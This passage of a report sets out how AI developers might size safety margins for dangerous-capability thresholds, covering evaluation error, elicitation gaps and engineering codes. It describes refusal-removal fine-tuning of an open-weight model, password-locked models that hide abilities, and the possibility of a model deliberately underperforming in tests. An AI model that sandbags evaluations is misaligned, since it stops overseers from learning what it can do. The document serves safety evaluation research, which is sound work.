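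p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Uneventful releases | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A record of 20 uneventful releases is not enough to rule out a 1 in 8 chance of catastrophe from each release. The true chance may be far lower, and there may be good reasons to think so, such as the practical difficulty of making a weapon, but the record adds little to those reasons.

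The record is even less informative about margins, because a model can cross a threshold without causing a catastrophe. Suppose again that 1 in 100 unnoticed crossings leads to one. Even if 100 released models had all been over the threshold, there would be a 37 percent chance of no catastrophe. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish a margin that always works from one that always fails. Retesting old models with newer methods is more informative, because it can detect crossings that did no harm.

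The formula also assumes that all the models are equally dangerous. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon will be harmless whatever margin its developer keeps, so its record is no evidence about a model that might. Only releases of models close to the threshold and without the stronger safeguards are relevant. Anthropic's recent models do not count towards the record for CB-1, its lower threshold for biological weapons, because the company applied the matching safeguards to them. If only five releases qualify, the upper bound is 45 percent.

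Engineers have far more evidence. Proske estimates that there are 5.25 million bridges, and at the observed rate about 600 collapse each year. New types of structure have been more dangerous. In France, builders put up more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830, and enthusiasm for them ended only when one collapsed in 1850, killing over 200 people. Even if none of 200 bridges had collapsed, that would have shown only that each bridge's chance of collapse was below about 1.5 percent.

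According to *Structural Safety*, an overview of the field, design codes are meant for areas that involve no critical risks to society and where engineers have significant past experience. The most capable AI models do involve such risks, and engineers don't yet have significant experience with them.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU Code of Practice lets a developer justify a new model partly by comparing it with an older one. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's chapter on safety and security, the older model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

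- It was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition resembles calibration to past practice, because a model from before the Code can become a reference without a full assessment under the new rules. The third condition prevents the developer from relying on the model's history if there is evidence against it.

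A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm and knows of no difference from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer has to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code does not specify how wide. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip evaluation of that risk by independent outside experts.

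Comparing a new model with a reference model is a sounder use of the past than counting uneventful releases, because it applies only to models that are no more capable than the reference, and so cannot justify one that advances the frontier. Using the same tests for both models also cancels some errors, as in the 1980 calibration, because the comparison is still correct if testers underestimate both by the same amount. But if the new model is harder to test, for example because it refuses more often, it may look similar to the reference while being more capable.

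Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal capability when both models score near the top of the scale, as Anthropic's models did on most of the company's tests of autonomous work by early 2026. The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, but this helps only if harder tests exist.

Another weakness is that small increases can accumulate. If a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, ten increases of 5 percent would compound to 63 percent, although no single step looked important. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with one that has had a full assessment.

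An error about one reference model also affects every model that relies on it. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time to rely on a failed comparison for a model that people are already using.

### Comparisons with competitors' models

Companies can also compare a model with their competitors' models. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. For example, if anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding a new one may prevent little harm.

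The company's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It changed this commitment in 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

The argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker could use either. Together they create a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe. If either company withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other, so each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, and neither company's analysis includes the 1 percent.

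Calibration to past practice at least starts from designs that society has accepted after long experience. A competitor's model, by contrast, may be only weeks old, and its release shows that one company was willing to take the risk. If every developer accepts whatever risk its least careful rival accepts, the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

A marginal argument also cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold, because a model's capabilities do not depend on its competitors. It can only change the estimate of how much harm an unnoticed crossing would add. If that estimate falls tenfold, the permitted chance of an unnoticed crossing rises tenfold. The developer can then justify a much thinner margin, but only while the competing models remain available and equally unprotected.

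Anthropic's policy places some limits on the use of this argument. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it alone.

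## The margin for evaluation error

An AI developer has so little past practice to calibrate against that it has to estimate each source of uncertainty directly. Adding tasks to an evaluation reduces the error due to chance, but adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce the error due to a poor match between the test and the dangerous ability. Both kinds of error remain even when testers prompt the model well and give it good tools.

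### Sampling error

Suppose a model succeeds on 20 of 100 test tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Test tasks often come in families, such as four questions about the same virus, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. When every family is the same size, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 families of four and a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows 2.5 times, so the 100 tasks give only as much precision as 40 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 6.3 points.

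If the pass mark is 30 percent, the model's score is 2.5 uncorrected standard errors below it. That looks like a β of 2.5, or a 1 in 160 chance of error. With the corrected standard error, β is 1.6 and the chance is about 1 in 18.

The correction can be larger on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller tested Anthropic models on it, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected 0.44. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10 percent.

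Testers can also let a model attempt each task several times. This reduces the error from chance in the attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance, and even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds. Repeating a task adds almost no information when the model always succeeds or always fails on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

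Comparisons between models are also subject to evaluation error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.7 points. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 4 points. A developer that wants to call a new model "similarly safe" under the EU Code should therefore compare the two models task by task.

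### Rare successes

A model that fails all 60 attempts at a dangerous task may still have a success rate as high as 4.9 percent. The formula for uneventful releases gives this upper bound because a model with that success rate would fail 60 times in a row 5 percent of the time. A person who could make 50 attempts with such a model, and could recognise a success, would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one. If the 60 attempts came in families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they would provide only as much information as 24 independent attempts, and the upper bound would rise to about 12 percent.

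Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 independent attempts, which is rarely practical for a task that lasts hours. One alternative is to split the task into steps and give the model a correct version of the earlier steps before it tries each new one. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model attempts each step 20 times and succeeds 6, 4 and 2 times. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 percent, from 60 attempts in total. One standard error is a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. The estimate assumes that the model would do as well continuing from its own work as from the correct version, and it leaves out any other route to the goal.

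Testers can also extrapolate from easier tasks. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it, and fits a curve to each model's results. METR (2026) gives an equation that is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the human time for the task, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On a task 20 times as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 1 in 21 if s is 1, but 1 in 401 if s is 2. A moderate error in the steepness therefore greatly changes the estimate of rare successes.

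### Graders and human baselines

If a grader passes 5 percent of failed attempts and rejects 10 percent of successful ones, a model with a true success rate of 20 percent will score 22 percent on average. Rejecting real successes is the worse error for safety because it makes the model look less capable than it is, while passing failures errs on the side of caution. If the grader misses 30 percent of successes, the upper bound on the model's success rate after 60 straight failures rises from 4.9 to 7 percent. A developer can estimate both error rates by having experts regrade a random sample. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for runs in which a model has cheated, and several people check the suspicious ones before METR changes any scores.

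Human baselines are another source of error. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the time. In METR's analysis, 80 percent of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, are the least likely to have any attempts to average.

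### How precise a time horizon is

METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws its task families at random, then the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon each time. Redrawing whole families accounts for clustering. METR (2026) puts the usual 95 percent interval at about a factor of two in each direction, but wider for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of the interval is what matters for a safety margin, and for Opus 4.6 it is 5.5 times the estimate.

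The intervals leave out some other errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14 percent. The table shows how much several choices and errors can change the horizon itself.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated horizon | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
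| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | METR |
| Correcting for random error in human times | About 30% lower for the best models, but possibly 0 to 60% | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Human times all wrong by the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

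Most of METR's alternatives would shorten the newest models' horizons, so they do not call for a wider margin. Counting failed human attempts, however, would lengthen the horizons. An error shared by all the human times partly cancels if the developer measures the hours in its threshold the same way, much as shared errors cancelled in the American calibration of 1980.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter estimated horizon for doing better. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, the curve would have been steeper and crossed the 50 percent line at a shorter task length, reducing the estimate from 12 hours to 9. The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.

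Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a fourfold margin in task length may cover a large gain in ability at some points on the scale but only a small one at others.

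### Whether the test tracks the dangerous ability

A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do so for about 60 percent of similar ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that applying the result to a real attack also requires assuming that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often do too little to check this assumption.

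Most of the evidence comes from software and research, where tests tend to make models look more capable than they are at real work. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI capabilities into hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

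The size of the gap depends on how much judgement a task requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a developer cannot apply a correction from one field to another.

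Trials with human users come closer to the ability named in a threshold. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had an AI model, so this figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total benefit of AI.

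A benchmark alone could not have predicted the 1.8. METR explains that researchers would also need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing the remaining work themselves to turn a time horizon into a speed-up. The trial is still a proxy for research, because the value of a research idea is harder to measure than a script's running time.

A test that overstates capability adds a hidden safety margin, but a biology test may instead understate it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test of one supposed obstacle, such as thinking up a new biological threat, and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Attackers could also combine two models, each supplying something the other lacks. Barnett and Thiergart add that a real setting may allow approaches that the test ruled out.

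### Saturated tests

A test can show how far a model is from a threshold only if the model fails some of the tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Testers then have to rely on other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. That judgement is useful, but testers cannot apply a partial factor to it.

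Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and take the highest level a model demonstrates as the estimate of its capability. In their model, tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold is:

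exp(−r × d)

Here d is how far the model is above the threshold, and r is the sensitivity of the tests per unit of danger. Suppose the unit is a doubling of capability and r is 1. A model one doubling above the threshold goes unnoticed 37 percent of the time, and a model three doublings above it 5 percent of the time. On average, the estimate is one doubling too low. Beyond the level of the hardest test, r is zero, so the estimate stops rising no matter how capable the models become.

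A larger partial factor cannot fix this, because a saturated test gives only a lower limit on capability, and multiplying a lower limit does not turn it into an upper one. The developer has to either use harder tests or assume that the model has reached the threshold. Harder tests take a lot of expert time, since timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but even with these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

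### How structural codes treat test results

Structural engineers sometimes have to infer a strength from a few tests, for example when a manufacturer introduces a new type of bolt. Annex D of the Eurocode EN 1990 sets how cautious their estimate should be. They subtract a number of standard deviations from the average test result, and that number is larger when there are fewer tests. It is larger still if they have to estimate the standard deviation from the same tests instead of knowing it from experience.

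| Number of tests | Characteristic value, scatter unknown | Characteristic value, scatter known | Design value, scatter unknown | Design value, scatter known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 1.89 | None given | 3.56 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.80 | 7.85 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| Very many | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

Suppose the bolts have an average strength of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 10. After three tests, the characteristic value is 66 kilonewtons if the scatter is unknown and 81 if it is known. Thirty tests with unknown scatter give 83, so knowing the scatter beforehand raises the value nearly as much as 27 extra tests would. The record of past accuracy that the EU Code mentions could give an AI developer a similar advantage.

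Annex D also has a counterpart to proxy validity, a conversion factor which engineers apply for differences between the test and the real structure, such as member size, load duration and moisture. The Eurocode treats error in the calculation model separately. For loads, it suggests a factor of 1.05 to 1.15 in most common cases. To check a strength formula, engineers compare its predictions with test results, correct for the average error and allow for the remaining scatter.

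A developer could check a dangerous-capability test against human trials in the same way. In an invented example, trials of three past models show that they had 0.4, 0.5 and 0.625 times the capability that the test implied. The typical ratio is 0.5, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.223. With only three models and unknown scatter, the factor for a cautious estimate is:

0.5 × exp(3.37 × 0.223) ≈ 1.06

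The test overstated every model's capability by at least 60 percent, but three models are too few to justify reducing the measured value. If 30 models showed the same pattern, the factor would be 0.5 × exp(1.73 × 0.223), or about 0.74.

### The size of the error

Proxy error needs its own factor, which depends on the field. For software, the evidence suggests a factor below 1, but a developer should not use one until it has compared test results with real work for many models. For biological weapons, where a proxy could understate the danger, the factor should stay above 1 until trials with human users show otherwise.

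A test of 100 tasks with a score near 20 percent has a standard error of 4 points if the tasks are independent and about 12 if they are as clustered as DROP's questions. Covering the chance error with 95 percent confidence therefore requires an allowance of between 7 and 20 points.

For time horizons, METR's intervals support multiplying the estimate by 2 when the test has plenty of tasks the model cannot do, and by about 5.5 when the test is close to saturation. Either factor leaves about a 2.5 percent chance that the true horizon is longer than the multiplied estimate. The factors correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.87 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so converting the margin to effective compute requires knowing how much extra compute it takes to double the horizon.

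## The margin for incomplete elicitation

Even a large, realistic test measures only what its testers manage to get out of a model. In some experiments the elicitation gap is too small to detect, but in others the model can do several times as much as its testers found.

### An error in one direction

A working exploit shows that a model can write one, unless the grader is wrong or the model cheated. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical study of fine-tuning, notes that a latent ability may look the same as an absent one to anyone who sees only the model's answers. Training can distinguish the two, because a few examples may bring out a latent ability, while an absent one has to be taught. An attacker with few resources can also train the model on a few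 examples.

Elicitation errors therefore add a bias as well as scatter. Suppose capable users typically get twice as much out of a model as its testers do, measured in effective compute, and between one and four times as much in 95 percent of cases. A developer that allowed only for the scatter would multiply its result by 1.8 to be 95 percent confident. The right factor is 3.6, because it must also include the typical doubling. Both figures assume a lognormal distribution, which is only approximate because the true factor cannot be below 1. Running the same weak test on more tasks would not reduce either factor.

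### Refusals, prompts and tools

Removing a model's refusals can greatly change its score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, as dangerous as possible before release. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained this way scored above the human experts.

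The researchers also trained the model on biology and web browsing, assuming an attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars, but this helped less. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data for that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's older o3 model on one test and lower on the rest. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve its scores.

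Better prompts and tools have a mixed record. METR (2024) gave several GPT-4 agents 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. With the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5 percent, and the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

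A developer that tests a half-finished model can therefore miss most of its ability, but may miss much less if the model has been competently fine-tuned. METR still expected more room for improvement, because it could fine-tune the model only in the limited way that OpenAI offered customers, and its tasks were not especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably put more work into everyday skills than into the skills an attacker needs.

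METR (2026) also found little difference when it later compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its result.

Barnett and Thiergart cite a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory bug. Another team built a new scaffold around the same model, which then exploited 71 percent of the bugs on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The original testers had elicited little of what the model could do on these bugs, but the scaffold came after their test, so some of the gain may count as later improvement rather than an elicitation gap.

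de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report something similar from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. OpenAI had found GPT-5 about as good at hacking exercises as o3. Inside XBOW's agent, GPT-5 passed 79 percent of the company's benchmark, compared with 55 percent for a combination of Anthropic and Google models, and o3 had never been much use there. XBOW is advertising its product, and it compared different models in one agent, not one model with and without the agent, so these figures do not measure the elicitation gap directly. But they do suggest that two models can look equal in a developer's tests and differ widely in better hands. That is a problem for the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule.

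### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

Letting a model try again is the cheapest way to get more from it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with no outside help and eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The attacker starts with an openly available model that solved 58 percent of 36 hacking exercises written for high-school students, and can improve it in five ways: more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrites after each failure, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and a scaffold that the model redesigns.

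Rewriting the prompts worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40 percent, to above 81 percent. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs also helped with new exercises, but too much fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied, so it gained less from extra attempts. The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the target. An attacker can keep trying to crack a copied file, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

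The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied budgets on a larger scale. A budget is the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model may read and write during one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget far above the usual level and let models submit as many answers as they liked. In half the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains for six models in percentage points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

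| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
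| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, which overstates the success of a user who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting doubled the success rate when the models received feedback, but raised it by only 39 percent when they did not. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The allowance for repeated attempts should be larger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, while someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may not know for weeks.

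### Models with a known hidden ability

None of these experiments shows how much ability remained undiscovered, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

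Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also recovered hidden ability in the others.

Fine-tuning worked much less well with poor examples. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden capability, however many examples it was trained on. This matters in practice because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

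Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, not examples of them. It recovered most of the locked model's ability to write and criticise code, but did much worse in mathematics, where the model was initially so weak that it produced few correct answers to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid abilities more thoroughly by disrupting the model's internal processing whenever the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task.

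Both experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is, since a skill that researchers deliberately trained into a model and then hid is probably easier to elicit than one that nobody has noticed. They also suggest that the allowance should be largest where testers have no good examples to train the model on. Testers can find good examples of undergraduate laboratory work, which is relevant to Anthropic's lower biological threshold, but they may have none for the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons.

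### Estimating the gap from an effort curve

To estimate what an attacker would get from a model, a developer can test it at several levels of effort and see how fast the score rises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score on AISI's hacking exercises. Models could solve about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 an attempt.

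A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon for hacking, at an 80 percent success rate, grew from about 2 hours to about 14.

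The horizon grew sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold, so it grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.65. If the trend continued, an attacker who increased the budget another tenfold would lengthen the horizon by a further factor of 4.5, at about $100 an attempt. If the curve levelled off at 50 million tokens, the attacker would gain nothing.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if its final stretch rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By that test, all ten models they examined on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual budget.

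When a curve is still rising, the estimate depends on the ceiling that the developer assumes. In an invented example, a developer gives a model 400 dangerous tasks and spends $1, $10 and then $100 on each. The model solves 10, 18 and 28 percent. A realistic attacker might spend $10,000 on a task, and the pass mark is 50 percent. The developer fits this curve:

score = C ÷ (1 + (m/E)^s)

E is the spending per task, C is the ceiling, m is the spending at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and s is the steepness. The table shows the fitted scores for three assumed ceilings.

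| Ceiling | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 19% | 28% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| 100% | 10% | 17% | 28% | 43% | 58% |

All three curves pass within about a point of the measured scores, well within the chance error of roughly two points, so the data cannot show which curve is right. But the attacker falls short of the pass mark on two curves and easily exceeds it on the third.

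The developer can turn this into a distribution by giving each ceiling a probability. If it gives the highest ceiling 25 percent, the attacker has about a 25 percent chance of passing the mark. That is far too high, because with the earlier example's target β of 2.33 and the Eurocodes' sensitivity factor of 0.7, a design value has to cover about 95 percent of cases. The developer therefore has to plan for a score of 58 percent and treat the model as over the mark, or collect more evidence. Testing at $1,000 per task would help a great deal, since the curves are five or six points apart at that budget, and a score of 33 percent would make the highest ceiling very unlikely.

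Some formulas hide this choice. Wei and colleagues note that the success rate over k attempts often follows:

success rate = exp(−a × k^(−b))

With positive a and b, this always approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts increases. A developer that uses it has assumed the highest ceiling, perhaps without noticing. This assumption is cautious, but it could rule out almost any model if the attacker's budget is large enough.

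Each curve also describes only one method. Spending more with the original scaffold might never have revealed what GPT-4 Turbo could do with the new one. Testers should therefore try several methods, including fine-tuning, at each level of effort and plot the best score.

Anyone setting this margin also has to decide whose elicitation effort to extrapolate to. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects what people could plausibly reach by enhancing the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for promising fine-tuning and tools without linking them to what likely attackers would do.

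### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of them. More fine-tuning or a better scaffold might always make a model succeed at a task it had failed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise treats a developer's result as a lower bound. It asks developers to publish their test conditions so that others know what the developers did not try.

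Engineers can design a roof without proving how much snow could fall on it, because a partial factor needs only a value that the snow load is unlikely to exceed. Similarly, a developer can't prove how much an attacker could get out of a model, but setting a margin requires only the probability that a particular kind of attacker will get more than the margin allows.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests supporting such an estimate by comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. The essay accepts that no team can stand in for the whole research community, and recommends repeating the tests as the community's methods improve. It also accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin covers the shortfall.

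Barnett and Thiergart concede part of this. They write that, for misuse, testers need to find only what people could draw out of the model, not everything it could ever do. But they doubt that testers can match a hostile government, partly because its abilities are secret. The comparison would fail altogether if a model deliberately underperformed in tests, because testers could then learn little about what it can do, however hard they tried.

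The objection also applies to the probability itself. To confirm from experience that a factor covers 95 percent of cases, a developer would need about 60 models whose users never exceeded it, and few developers have released that many. Most therefore have to assume a distribution. A distribution fitted to METR's small gains would give a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's almost no probability. A safer one would include some chance that the testers have missed a much better method.

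For software tasks, METR's results suggest a margin of less than a factor of 2 in time horizon, if testers have fine-tuned the model competently and raised the token budget until performance levelled off. For hacking tests that stop at 2.5 million tokens, a developer needs a factor of about 7 just to match the performance AISI found at 50 million. AISI also cites research that estimates elicitation techniques improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If testers used none of these techniques, the developer could need a margin for elicitation alone that is larger than Anthropic's old sixfold buffer.

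## The margin for improvement after testing

A test result that is accurate when reported can be too low a few months later, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. The margin for this improvement depends on how fast these discoveries raise the model's capabilities and how long the developer takes to test again and act on the result.

### How a finished model gains ability

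People can improve a model after its test in four main ways. They can connect it to new tools, such as a search engine or a laboratory robot, or fine-tune it on a small set of good examples. They can use more computation on each answer, for instance by having the model write a hundred solutions and submitting the best. They can also combine it with other models, which may check its work or supply examples for it to learn from.

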